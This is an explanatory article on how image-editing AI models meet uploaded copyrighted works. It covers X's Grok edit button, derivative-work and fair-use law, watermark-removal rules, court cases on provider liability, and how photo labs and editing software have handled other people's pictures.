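# How an image model should respond when a user uploads someone else's protected work

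## What an editing model receives, and what makes an upload someone else's protected work

An editing model is a generative AI system that takes an image and an instruction, usually a typed sentence, and returns a changed or new image. People use these models through chatbots, phone apps and social networks for tasks such as removing a stranger from a holiday photo, colouring a sketch or putting a product against a better background. An upload is any image the user supplies, whether the model is to change it or only borrow from it. Many uploads are third-party works, meaning pictures, characters or designs whose rights belong to someone other than the user. A company that offers an editing model has to decide how the model should respond to these works, usually without knowing who made the picture or what its maker allows.

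The social network X brought the issue to a wide audience in December 2025, when it added an "Edit image" button to the pictures in its web version, whoever had posted them. A user clicked the button and typed a change, and Grok, the AI model of Elon Musk's company xAI, returned the altered picture in seconds. The person who had posted the picture received no notice and could not opt out. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* describes a demonstration, shared by Musk, in which a user added two children to a photo of a couple.

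The button let people edit someone else's image with one click, but the capability was older. Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025) reports that X's mobile app already had it by April 2025, behind a press-and-hold menu that few people noticed. 80 Level's *Twitter/X Now Lets Anyone AI-Edit Your Images, And There's No Opting Out* (2025) acknowledges that anyone could already download a picture and alter it elsewhere.

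Artists objected mainly to the lack of consent. Creative Bloq collected posts from illustrators who said they would stop uploading their work to X. Boichi, the artist of the manga *Dr. Stone*, paused publication of his comics and illustrations there. In a statement printed in Niche Gamer's *X adds Grok-powered AI image editor, raising concerns from Dr. Stone creator*, he wrote that he did not fear AI but could not accept his works being "used, learned from, or exploited" without consent or proper compensation. Some artists saved their drawings as GIFs because the edit button did not appear on them, but this reduced the image quality. Glaze and Nightshade, which artists use to disrupt AI training on their pictures, did not help because editing an image involves no training.

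X later narrowed the feature, though not chiefly for artists. In January 2026, after users had used it to undress people in photographs, xAI limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). In March, X added a setting meant to block Grok from modifying a user's pictures. Weatherbed (2026), in *X says you can block Grok from editing your photos*, tested it by posting a picture with the setting on and trying to edit it from other accounts. The setting stopped only requests that tagged Grok in a reply. A free account could still press and hold the picture, open it in the Grok app and edit it there. Weatherbed could also remove the block by saving the picture and uploading it again. The same workaround applies on any platform that stores the preference with the post, because saving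 the file does not save the preference.

Meta dropped a similar plan faster on Instagram, where Boichi had moved his drawings. In July 2026, its Muse Image tools drew on other people's Instagram posts unless those people opted out. *Meta Removes Latest AI Integration On Instagram Following SAG-AFTRA Backlash* (Kotzer, 2026) reports that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA demanded an opt-in and Meta withdrew the feature within days.

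### How an edit differs from a picture made from text

A generator that works from text alone typically starts from random noise and refines it in steps into a picture that fits the words. An editing model also receives the uploaded image. Software converts the upload into an array of numbers that records its shapes, colours and layout, and converts the instruction into another array. The model uses both arrays at every step as it builds the output. Developers commonly train such models on before-and-after pairs of pictures, each with an instruction describing the change, so that the model learns to change what the instruction mentions and leave the rest alone.

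Current products give users fine control over which parts of an image are kept. xAI's Imagine Image 2.0, released in August 2026, can change one region while leaving the others as they are, cut out a subject onto a transparent background, extend a picture to a new shape, and combine up to five reference images, according to 凤凰网's *全球第二：马斯克SpaceXAI推出Imagine Image 2.0* (2026), a Chinese report of the launch. Each of these functions matters for copyright. An edit to one corner reproduces the rest of the picture, a cut-out can lift a character from its scene for use in another, and five reference images may include work from five rights holders.

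A model generating an image from text is likely to closely copy a particular drawing only if it learned that drawing, or many like it, in training. An editing model receives the protected expression with the request, so it can reproduce an illustration that an artist published this morning, long after training ended. Keeping an artist's work out of the training data therefore does not prevent copying by upload, and a filter that searches prompts for the names of artists and characters will not flag "make the background blue".

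### What the rights cover

Copyright gives the maker of an original work a set of exclusive rights. For a picture, these include the rights to copy it, adapt it, distribute copies and display it in public. A work needs little creativity to qualify. In a photograph, the choice of angle, lighting and timing can be enough, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *What Photographers Should Know about Copyright*, and the rights begin when the photographer takes the picture.

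A work doesn't need to be registered or carry a © to be protected by copyright. Under Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, reproduced in KEI's *1971 revision of Berne* (1971), enjoyment of the rights "shall not be subject to any formality". In the United States, the owner of an American work must still register it before suing for infringement in federal court. A missing copyright notice doesn't mean a picture is free to use, because the United States made notices optional for works published from March 1989 onwards.

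Editing bears most directly on the adaptation right, the copyright owner's exclusive right to make or authorise new works based on an existing one. Lawyers call these derivative works. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright in Derivative Works and Compilations* lists among its examples a drawing based on a photograph and a sculpture based on a drawing. Adding new material does not remove the need for permission, because the copyright in a lawful derivative work covers only the new material, and copyright does not extend to any part of a work that uses the old material unlawfully.

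Copyright can protect a character separately from any single picture of it. American courts ask, roughly, whether the character is distinctive and consistent enough for people to recognise it wherever it appears. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied such a test to the Batmobile in *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015). So if a user uploads a photo of a toy and asks for the same figure on a skateboard, the resulting picture may infringe even if it copies no existing drawing.

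Logos often fall under trademark law rather than copyright law. The U.S. Copyright Office's *What Visual and Graphic Artists Should Know about Copyright* notes that a stylised word may be too simple for copyright. Such a word may still be protected as a trademark, a sign that tells buyers whose goods they are looking at. Trademark law mostly concerns commercial use that could confuse buyers, so the same logo may be harmless in a school presentation and unlawful on a shirt for sale.

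Rights information is a watermark, signature, notice or metadata that identifies who made or owns a work. American law calls it copyright management information and covers it in section 1202 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code. The definition includes the work's title, the names of its author and owner, the terms of use, and identifying numbers or links. Removing this information intentionally and without authority is unlawful if the person knows, or in a civil case has reasonable grounds to know, that the removal will enable or conceal an infringement. A photographer who has lost the clean file therefore does nothing wrong by asking an editing model to remove her own watermark from the surviving copy.

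Copyright protects the expression of ideas and facts but not the ideas and facts themselves, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*. Anyone may draw a cat in a space suit, but tracing a particular illustrator's cat requires permission or an exception. Style, in the sense of a general manner of drawing or lighting, is ordinarily unprotected too. This distinction is harder to maintain in editing than in conversation, because a user who uploads an illustration "just for the style" also supplies its composition and figures, which the model may reproduce in the output. If the model repaints somebody's photograph as a watercolour, the underlying photograph still belongs to the photographer, even though anyone may use the watercolour style.

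### Three questions in place of one

Nearly every recent photograph or drawing is therefore under copyright from the moment someone makes it. The main exceptions are works too simple to qualify, works whose makers have given up their rights and, in the United States at least, pictures that a machine produced without a human author. Whether an upload is protected rarely decides how a model should respond, because a check that blocked every protected upload would also block users' own snapshots.

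It is more useful to ask who holds the rights, whether the user has permission, and whether the use needs permission. A use is unauthorised if the user lacks permission and no legal exception applies. Exceptions such as American fair use depend on the purpose and circumstances of the use.

A picture is poor evidence of whether its owner has permitted edits, as X's terms of service show. In the October 2026 text, which ConductAtlas' *Content License Including AI Training* reproduces, people who post give X a licence to "adapt, modify" and distribute their content, and to sublicense it, meaning to pass the permission on to others. Roboin's writer thinks this may cover edits by other users, but advises against making them. If that reading is right, some of the artists who objected in December had already agreed to the edits they objected to. But people can license only the rights they hold.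 Posters promise X that they hold the necessary rights, in a clause that ConductAtlas also records, but a fan who reposts a film studio's artwork cannot give permission on the studio's behalf. Two identical copies of a drawing on X may therefore differ in whether the person who posted them had the right to license them.

### Eight ordinary uploads

A user who uploads her own pencil drawing and asks for colour holds the rights and needs nobody's permission. She may need permission if she made the drawing as part of her job, since her employer then normally owns it, or if it shows a film company's character, since the company has rights in the character.

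Suppose a couple wants to remove a fire extinguisher from the background of their wedding photo. The studio or its photographer normally holds the copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Photography & Copyright* (2019) says that owning a photo does not give you the copyright, "even if it is a photo of you". Paying for the shoot doesn't usually transfer it either, because a transfer must be in writing, according to *General Copyright FAQs* from the trade body Professional Photographers of America. Whether the couple has permission to edit the photo therefore depends on their contract, which may allow prints without mentioning retouching. In that case, whether they need permission depends on how their country's law treats private use. Taken literally, the Copyright Office's leaflet would have them ask the studio first, though few studios would care about one retouched print in an album.

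When a user licenses a stock photo, the photographer or agency keeps the copyright and the user buys permission to use the photo. Most commercial uses need that permission, so the key question is whether it covers altering the photo, advertising with it, or uploading it to an AI tool. Proof of the license is in an account record or invoice, which the model does not receive.

A freelance designer uploads a client's logo and asks to see it on a coffee cup. The client owns the trademark and probably any copyright, unless an earlier designer never signed the copyright over. Using the logo commercially would normally require the client's permission, which the designer has through the client's brief. A counterfeiter without that permission could upload the same file and make the same request.

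Memes combine several people's work. The image is usually a film frame, a press photo or a stranger's snapshot whose maker still holds the rights, and the caption is often too short to be copyrighted. A user who wants a new caption almost never has permission, although rights holders tolerate most memes. Whether she needs permission depends on the joke and the country. Many countries allow some parody and comment, but a company that uses the meme in an advertisement has a much weaker case.

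A museum's scan of a seventeenth-century painting is the only one of the eight uploads likely to be entirely free of copyright. The painter's rights have expired or never existed. The scan could have its own copyright only if it added something original, and a faithful reproduction generally does not. A federal court in New York ruled this way in *Bridgeman Art Library v. Corel* (1999), and the European Union put a similar rule in its 2019 copyright directive. Copyright law therefore requires no permission, though the museum's website may attach contractual terms to the download. For other paintings, the age needs checking, because work by a painter who died in 1970 is still in copyright in most of Europe.

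A critic asks the model to brighten a film still and circle a detail for a review. The studio holds the rights and the critic has no licence, but she probably doesn't need one, because criticism is among the purposes that copyright exceptions most commonly cover. If the model refused because the still is protected and she lacks permission, it would probably be blocking a lawful use.

In the last case, a user copies an illustration from an artist's page and asks the model to remove the signature and change the colours so they can sell it as a print. The artist holds the rights and has not given the permission this use requires. This is the clearest unauthorised use of the eight because of what the user asks for. If the user had wanted the same illustration annotated for a class on composition, an exception might well have applied. The model would also have received the same image if the artist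 had uploaded it herself to try a new palette before printing, but she would not have needed anyone's permission.

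## What the law asks of the user and of the company

The law leaves providers to decide whether to make most edits. No US statute requires a company to check uploads for third-party works before its model edits them, and copyright law does not penalise a company for declining a lawful edit. A provider must stop when a court orders it to. Otherwise, the law mainly imposes liability afterwards. A company may have to pay if it made an infringing picture itself, profited from infringement it could have controlled, encouraged infringement, or removed rights information knowing that this would help someone infringe. The European Union and China impose further duties on some services. As of late 2026, no reported US ruling settles who is responsible when a user uploads somebody else's picture and a model edits it, so providers have to reason from related cases.

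Whether the company is liable usually depends first on whether the user's edit is lawful. If it is, there is normally no infringement for which the company could be liable.

### Fair use and the Warhol case

In the United States the main exception is fair use. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors that judges weigh together:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
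- the nature of the original work
- how much of the original the user took, and how important that part was
- the effect on the market for the original, or on its value

The leading case on turning a photograph into a new picture is *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023. Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981. Three years later, *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to let an artist use the photo as a reference for one illustration. The artist, Andy Warhol, made the illustration and then 15 more portraits from the same photo. When Prince died in 2016, the publisher Condé Nast paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put one of these, an orange silkscreen, on a magazine cover. Goldsmith received no payment or credit for the cover.

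The foundation argued that Warhol had given the photo a new meaning by turning a vulnerable young man into an icon. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that a new meaning was not enough and that the first factor favoured Goldsmith. The photo and the silkscreen had substantially the same purpose, since both were portraits of Prince that a magazine could license for a story about him. The use was also commercial, and the foundation gave no good reason for borrowing this photo in particular. It might have had one if the silkscreen had commented on the photo. Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought the majority had undervalued what Warhol added and that the ruling would stifle new art.

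The Court ruled only on the first factor and only on the 2016 licence. It gave no opinion on whether Warhol was entitled to make the portraits. In a concurrence, Justice Gorsuch suggested that showing the same silkscreen in a non-profit museum might well be fair use. Whether an image infringes can therefore depend on how it is used.

Suppose a user uploads a press photographer's portrait of a singer and asks for a flat, brightly coloured version to run beside an article about the singer. This is probably not fair use. The purpose is close to the one in *Warhol*, because the edit illustrates the article in place of the photo. The portrait is a creative work, and the edit keeps its pose, expression and lighting. Photographers sell such portraits to magazines, so a free substitute costs them a sale.

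The critic who wants a film still brightened and a detail circled has a much better case. She uses the frame to make a point about the film. The film is highly creative, which counts against her, but she takes only one of the roughly 170,000 frames in a two-hour film, and nobody will look at her annotated still instead of watching the film. The two edits differ mostly in what the user will do with the output, which the instruction "flatten the colours" would not reveal.

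Some photographs get less protection than others, but this rarely helps someone who edits an upload. In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) explain that standard product photos generally receive only "thin" protection, which covers exact or nearly exact copying. A second photographer may therefore shoot the same bottle from a similar angle. An edit, however, starts from the first photographer's file and usually keeps most of it, and even thin protection covers that kind of copying.

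### Quotation, parody and pastiche in the European Union

The EU's 2001 copyright directive, known as the InfoSoc Directive, gives a closed list of exceptions, and a use must fit one of them because EU law has no open-ended test like fair use. Even then, the use must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the rights holder.

The quotation exception covers purposes such as criticism and review. The work must already be lawfully public, the user must name the source and author where possible, and the quotation must go no further than its purpose requires. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in 2019 that a quotation must also enter into a dialogue with the work it quotes. The exception covers the critic's use of a still from a film if she credits the film, but not a designer's use of a picture in an advertisement because it looks good.

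The Court defined parody in *Deckmyn* (2014). A Flemish nationalist politician had handed out calendars whose cover reworked a drawing from a 1961 comic book. The original showed a benefactor scattering coins, and the new version replaced him with the mayor of Ghent and changed the people picking up the money. The Court held that a parody must evoke an existing work, differ from it noticeably, and express humour or mockery, but need not be about the original. National courts must still strike a fair balance, and the Court accepted that the comic's owners had a legitimate interest in not having their work associated with a discriminatory message.

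Pastiche had no settled EU definition until 14 April 2026, when the Court decided *Pelham II*, a dispute over a short sample of Kraftwerk's "Metall auf Metall" in a German hip-hop song. According to the law firm Simkins in *Kraftwerk revisited* (2026), a pastiche must evoke one or more existing works while being noticeably different from them. It must also use their protected, characteristic elements in a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with them. Courts assess both points objectively. Greenberg Traurig expects the test to guide the visual arts as well as music (*CJEU Clarifies the ‘Pastiche’ Exception Under EU Copyright Law*).

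The definition leaves room for some edits that are not funny. A picture that puts a recognisable comic hero into a Dutch still life might qualify if viewers can see how it responds to the comic. Recolouring an artist's illustration to sell it as a print almost certainly would not, because the result differs little from the original and does not respond to it. The Court refused to treat pastiche as a general permission for creative reuse, and Szczepanski (2026) reports in *Kraftwerk Case* that it also excluded plagiarism.

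National law still matters because, as the lawyers Veliscu and Tihon point out, the 2001 directive let countries omit the parody and pastiche exceptions, and a 2019 directive made them compulsory only for certain online uses. In some countries, the same edit may therefore be lawful on a sharing platform but doubtful on a printed poster. None of these rulings involved an AI system. The IP Helpdesk's *CJEU Grand Chamber rules on music sampling and pastiche* (2026) covers the Court's first hearing on generative AI, in *Like Company v Google*, a dispute over a chatbot's use of press articles.

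### Why removing a watermark is a different request

Section 1202, the US law on rights information, creates a claim separate from copyright infringement. A rights holder who sues over the removal of this information must prove that the removal was intentional and that the defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that it would help or hide an infringement. If a program accidentally drops a photo's metadata while resizing it, the claim fails on the first requirement. If a critic removes a distracting mark for a fair use, the claim probably fails on the second, because there is no infringement to help or hide.

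The Ninth Circuit enforced the second requirement in *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018). Two photographers sued a company whose software stripped metadata from the house photos that estate agents uploaded. They lost because, although someone might one day copy a photo without its metadata, they had no evidence that the company knew, or had reason to know, that this was likely. The court said that a past pattern of conduct could have supplied such evidence.

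Most instructions to an editing model don't show either state of mind. "Remove the watermark" does show an intention to remove it, so the only remaining question is why the user wants it removed. The watermark itself may be some evidence of the purpose. Stock agencies put watermarks on their free previews and give buyers a clean file, so a person who wants the mark removed from a preview has often not paid. A provider that receives and records many such requests would find it harder than CoreLogic did to argue that it had no reason to expect infringement. Statutory damages range from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation.

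Courts have so far applied the section to AI mainly in disputes over training data. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York let the *Daily News* and the Center for Investigative Reporting pursue removal claims against OpenAI but dismissed *The New York Times*'s removal claim and all removal claims against Microsoft, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). In December 2025, he confirmed that a claim for intentional removal can survive an early motion to dismiss, according to *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025). A California judge dismissed a 3D artist's similar suit against Meta in August 2026 but let the artist amend it, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*. None of these rulings decides whether the user or the company "removes" a watermark when a model paints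 over it at the user's request.

### Who makes the copy

A company infringes directly if it makes, adapts or distributes the protected picture itself without permission, even if it had no idea whose picture it was. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) puts statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement is wilful. For an editing model, it therefore matters a great deal whether the company or the user does the copying.

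US appeals courts have generally looked for a deliberate act by the defendant. In *CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004), estate agents had uploaded CoStar's photographs to LoopNet, a rival property website. The court held that direct liability takes more than "mere ownership of a machine used by others to make illegal copies". Four years later, another appeals court decided that when a cable customer recorded a programme on the company's remote equipment, the customer made the copy.

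A company whose model edits uploaded images can make this argument more strongly than one whose model works from text alone, because the user chooses the protected work, supplies it and says what to do with it. Haviv and colleagues treat the wording of the prompt and the amount of information the user supplies as important when a model reproduces a work, and a user who uploads the work supplies about as much as possible. But unlike a photocopier, which returns what it is given, an editing model determines what every new part of the picture looks like. This happens on the company's own servers, and it may be the relevant act for the adaptation right.

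In *GEMA v. OpenAI* (2025), the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI, rather than its users, was responsible when ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics in response to simple prompts. This is a first-instance judgment, and it rests partly on the fact that the lyrics came from the model. When a user uploads a protected work, the material comes from the user instead.

### Liability for what users do

If the user makes the copy, the company can still be liable for the user's infringement. Lawyers call this secondary liability. US courts recognise two kinds, contributory and vicarious, and the Supreme Court sharply narrowed contributory liability in March 2026.

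In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), known as the Betamax case, film studios wanted to hold Sony liable because people used its video recorders to copy films. The Court refused because the recorders had substantial lawful uses, such as taping a programme to watch later. In *Grokster* (2005), it decided that a distributor of file-sharing software could be held liable because it had encouraged infringement, for instance by marketing to users of Napster, a service known for pirated music.

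Lower courts also held companies liable if they knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. A jury used that theory to award music companies $1 billion against Cox, an internet provider. Over two years Cox had received at least 163,148 infringement notices and had cut off 32 subscribers for infringement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. In *Cox v. Sony*, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Seven justices held that contributory liability requires intent, not just knowledge that some customers will infringe. A rights holder can show intent only by proving that the company induced the infringement or that its service is tailored to infringement.

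An ordinary photo editor has many lawful uses, so after *Cox* its provider should not become contributorily liable merely because an artist reports that users are altering her work. Marketing is riskier. Fenwick's *Knew It But Didn’t Stop It* lists forms of inducement that include advertising a service as a tool for infringement and instructing users how to infringe. An app that promised to remove watermarks from stock photos could be liable on either ground.

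Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had closed off other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting, without explaining why. Cotropia and Gibson argue in *Getting Online Copyright Right* (2026) that the majority misdescribed precedent and distorted the ordinary meaning of "intent". The ruling has quickly changed AI lawsuits. *The New York Times* dropped its contributory infringement claim against OpenAI in June (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*, 2026). In August, Judge Stein refused to let the newspaper add a new one against Microsoft.

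*Cox* did not change the rule on vicarious liability. A company is vicariously liable if it profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, whether or not it knows about the particular infringement. The appeals court had cleared Cox on this point because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. A provider that sells its editor by subscription can make the same argument. A rights holder would reply that people subscribe to make pictures of famous characters, and that a company that processes every prompt and image has far more control than one that only carries internet traffic. For editing models, vicarious liability is now probably the more serious of the two secondary claims.

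### Whether the hosting safe harbour covers a generator

Section 512 of the Copyright Act protects online services from damages for infringing material that users store on them. To qualify, a service must remove material when a rights holder sends a valid notice, have a policy for cutting off repeat infringers, and act on obvious infringement it learns about, even without a notice. It does not have to search for infringements.

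A company that stores users' uploads, or runs a public gallery of their pictures, can plausibly claim this protection for the storage. The protection probably does not extend to making the edited picture. The statute covers infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user", and the edited picture did not exist until the company's model produced it. A provider could point to rulings that let video sites convert uploaded files into other formats without losing protection, but changing a file's format does not alter the work. No reported decision has applied section 512 to the output of an image generator. A takedown form may therefore not protect a provider from claims about the edits themselves.

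Losing the safe harbour does not by itself make a company liable. The Supreme Court stressed in *Cox* that section 512 is only a defence and creates no liability.

### Disney and Universal v. Midjourney

The closest major US case to these questions is Disney and Universal's June 2025 lawsuit against the image generator Midjourney. In their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), the studios show Midjourney producing Darth Vader, Shrek, the Minions and dozens of other characters. They say that Midjourney itself makes the copies, but they also plead vicarious and contributory liability in case a court decides that the subscribers do. According to Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025), Midjourney relies on fair use and says that any infringement is by its users.

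In their complaint against Midjourney, Disney and Universal name two safeguards that other AI services already use: refusing prompts that are likely to produce infringing pictures, and screening each output before the subscriber sees it. They note that Midjourney already blocks prompts for nudity and violence, and argue that this proves it could block their characters too. They say they wrote to Midjourney asking for such measures before suing. By their account, Midjourney told Disney that it was reviewing the letter, never replied to Universal, and then released a new version. Disney made a similar complaint to Google by letter in December 2025.

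These are allegations, and Midjourney denies infringement. They show how rights holders use a company's existing filters as evidence of control, which matters for vicarious liability. They also suggest that refusing prompts would not be enough, because the complaint cites tests by Gary Marcus and Reid Southen in which the single word "screencap" produced Spider-Man and Elsa from *Frozen*. Neither of the two safeguards examines an uploaded image, although a check on outputs would catch a famous character carried over from one.

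The case has moved slowly, and the court has not ruled on fair use. In June 2026 the court decided that Disney need not disclose the prompts it had tried that did not produce pictures used in the complaint, according to *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026). Those prompts might have shown how often the model fails to produce a protected character. In July, Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim, citing *Cox*. The studios replied that Midjourney had intended to facilitate infringement and that its motion did not address vicarious liability, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). A September order set out how Midjourney must hand over its training data. Midjourney's motion was still pending in mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which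 Midjourney must copy all image* (2026).

Guidance is further away in the other large image case, the artists' suit against Stability AI, Midjourney and others. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) gives the new hearing date as September 2027. Even a clear ruling might not settle whether many edits infringe. Each output differs from its source, so courts may have to judge similarity and fair use one picture at a time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*.

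### The Ultraman rulings in China

Chinese courts have gone further in saying what a provider should do. Two of their rulings concern the Japanese superhero Ultraman, and only the second involved pictures supplied by users.

In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a website that returned pictures of Ultraman when users asked for him by name. Although the site used another company's model, the court held the site responsible for copying and adapting the character. It ordered the site to take steps such as keyword filtering so that normal prompts would no longer produce him, and awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. It also faulted the site for having no complaints channel and for not warning users about infringement.

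The second case concerned a platform in Hangzhou where users could upload pictures to train a small add-on to an image model, known as a LoRA, and share it with others. Some users had done this with pictures of Ultraman. Because the users had supplied the pictures, the Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable for helping them infringe rather than as the direct infringer. The court found that Ultraman was famous, the add-ons were easy to find on the site, the platform earned money from the service, and it could have taken reasonable measures to stop them. It awarded 30,000 yuan, and an appeal court upheld the ruling in December 2024.

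The Hangzhou platform was liable because it should have known about the infringement, a standard the US Supreme Court has since ruled out for contributory liability. A provider that offers one product in both countries may therefore be free to ignore an obvious character in the United States but be expected to act on it in China. The Hangzhou ruling does not cover every upload, because it dealt with add-ons that the platform displayed to the public. A private edit of an obscure illustration would give a provider much less reason to know about any infringement.

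### What Europe requires of a filter

Article 17 of a 2019 EU directive makes large sharing platforms responsible for protected works that their users post. A platform without a licence must make "best efforts" to keep out works that rights holders have identified to it. In practice, large platforms can do this only with automatic filters. Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the duty, arguing that such filters would block lawful speech, as they sometimes do.

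In *Poland v. Parliament* (2022), the Court upheld the duty but limited how platforms may carry it out. A filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content, and so might block lawful posts, would violate freedom of expression. The law also cannot require a platform to block material if the platform would have to assess for itself whether an exception applies. Platforms must let users post quotations, parodies and pastiches, and must offer a complaints process in which a person reviews the decision.

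Article 17 applies to services that store large amounts of users' uploads and show them to the public for profit. This covers social networks such as X and Instagram, but not a stand-alone editor that returns a picture only to the person who asked for it. The Court has not said how the article applies when a social network's own model makes the picture that a user then posts. The judgment is nevertheless the most direct statement from a high court of what an upload filter must be able to do. A filter that only matches pictures against a list of protected works falls short because it would recognise the critic's film still but not the review.

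Germany's 2021 law on these platforms shows one way to handle the uncertain cases. When the filter finds a match, the user can mark the post as legally permitted. If the post combines the borrowed picture with other content, the platform must normally leave it up until a person decides on the rights holder's complaint.

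## How photo editors, print shops and stock libraries treat other people's pictures

Companies handled other people's pictures long before editing models existed, and they generally ask more about rights the closer they come to selling the picture. Ordinary editing software opens almost any file without a rights check. Some print shops ask about rights before they make a copy, and stock libraries inspect pictures before offering them for sale. Large sharing sites mostly act on complaints, though some also compare new posts with works that rights holders have registered, as YouTube does with Content ID.

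### Editing software and the banknote exception

A conventional editor such as Photoshop does not check who owns a picture. A user can open a photographer's portrait, paint over the signature and save the result without a warning.

US courts have not demanded much more of such tools. In *Wolk v. Kodak Imaging Network, Inc. et al* (2012), the artist Sheila Wolk sued in a New York federal court after users of the photo-sharing site Photobucket copied and altered her paintings, in one case adding glitter and messages. She objected that Photobucket gave users tools that could hide or remove watermarks. According to the law professor Goldman (2012), in *Photobucket Qualifies for the 512(c) Safe Harbor (Again)*, the judge found that Photobucket did not encourage this use, so any interference with watermarks was the users' doing. The judge was applying a condition of the hosting safe harbour, not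 the separate law on rights information.

Banknotes are the well-known exception. Photoshop includes a counterfeit deterrence system that stops users from opening detailed images of them, as Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS* explains. The system first appeared in Photoshop CS in October 2003, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004). A group of central banks commissioned it and offered the code to software companies for free.

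The central banks have not published how banknote detection works, so most public knowledge comes from outside experiments. Tests by the computer scientist Steven Murdoch and others pointed to a digital watermark, a faint pattern in the printed design that software can detect but people don't notice. Many colour photocopiers instead detect a small group of printed rings. In both cases, the machine only has to find a signal that the issuer put there, not work out what the picture shows or why the user wants it. The system does not track users, according to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *CDS*.

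A hard block suits banknotes for several reasons. Issuers control every design, so they can mark every note before it circulates. Almost nobody has permission to reproduce a note at full detail, so few people lose anything when the program refuses. People who need a picture can check the central banks' website for images they may lawfully use. A counterfeit also directly harms whoever accepts it, because no one reimburses them, as the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Banknotes & Counterfeit Deterrence* points out.

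Even Photoshop's block on banknote images stops some lawful work. Some countries forbid any reproduction of banknotes, including for art and advertising, while others allow it within limits. Photoshop applies the block when the user opens the file, before the purpose is clear. Some artists and designers complained that it got in the way of legal uses.

Copyrighted pictures offer almost none of these advantages. Millions of people own the copyright in pictures, and most of them add no mark that software could rely on. Software that blocked these pictures the way it blocks banknotes would also stop many owners from editing their own work.

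### Why photo labs asked for a release

Photo labs had a stronger legal reason to ask questions. Printing a photograph makes a copy, and as Reese explains in *Innocent Infringement*, a 1931 Supreme Court ruling made clear that ignorance of who owns a picture is no defence in the United States. Staff used to handle each print job, so lawyers long assumed the lab was directly liable for any infringing prints.

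The leading case began in Iowa. Olan Mills, which ran more than 1,000 portrait studios, complained in 1986 that a lab called Linn Photo was copying its portraits. Olan Mills later hired a private investigator, who posed as a customer and ordered enlargements of four portraits, each with a copyright notice on the front and back. Linn Photo made all four. For at least three of them, the investigator signed the lab's "Permission to Copy Agreement", which stated that he owned the photograph, wanted the copy for personal use and would protect the lab from liability.

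In *Olan Mills, Inc. v. Linn Photo Co* (1991), the trial judge, Hansen, ruled for Linn Photo because Olan Mills had told its own investigator to order the copies and sign the form. He also noted that Olan Mills sometimes let customers get copies elsewhere, so not every copy of its portraits would infringe.

The appeals court reversed. Judge Beam's opinion in *Olan Mills Inc v. Linn Photo Co* (1994) distinguished owning a print from owning its copyright. Linn Photo had obtained a waiver from the person holding the print without asking whether the copyright owner agreed. The lab had drawn up the waiver form without a lawyer, to avoid liability, and could not reasonably rely on it given the printed notices and the studio's earlier complaint. One judge dissented, agreeing with Hansen that the studio had authorised the copies.

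The ruling concerned clearly marked photographs and a lab that already knew of the problem. It did not tell labs to judge whether an unmarked picture looked professional. Many began to do so anyway, partly because Professional Photographers of America sued Kmart in 1999. Kmart settled for $100,000 and agreed to stricter rules, and other labs grew more cautious, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A photo too good to be yours?*

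Digital cameras made it harder for print shops to tell whose picture a customer had brought in. Someone with a negative had probably taken the picture or had the right to print it, but a file on a disc gave the clerk no such evidence. Kodak's online print service hung professional pictures on the walls of its labs so that technicians would learn to recognize such work by signs like stylish backdrops behind posed children. Walmart told its staff to err on the side of protecting copyright, even if a customer insisted. *Printing labs face digital dilemma*, a 2005 Associated Press story in The Spokesman-Review, describes both practices.

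### People who could not print their own photos

Bill Wolfson, an amateur photographer in Ohio, took a close-up of two red berries in his garden and ordered Christmas cards of it from Walgreens. The shop rejected the picture as too professional. Wolfson pointed out that he had signed it in the corner, but the supervisor asked how she could know he was the photographer. She relented when he came in with his driving licence. As Wolfson told the Associated Press, anyone with editing software could have added their name to someone else's photograph.

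Customers could sometimes get photos printed by showing paperwork. A groom who had bought the rights to his wedding photos got them printed after he went home to fetch the document, according to the Star Tribune's *Who decides what is a professional photo?* (2010). A photographer who posted on a camera forum as Steve had taken his portraits himself, so he had nobody to ask for a release. He found a generic form online, used it to authorise himself to print his own pictures and had a notary witness it. The shop accepted the form, although it proved little more than that Steve had signed it.

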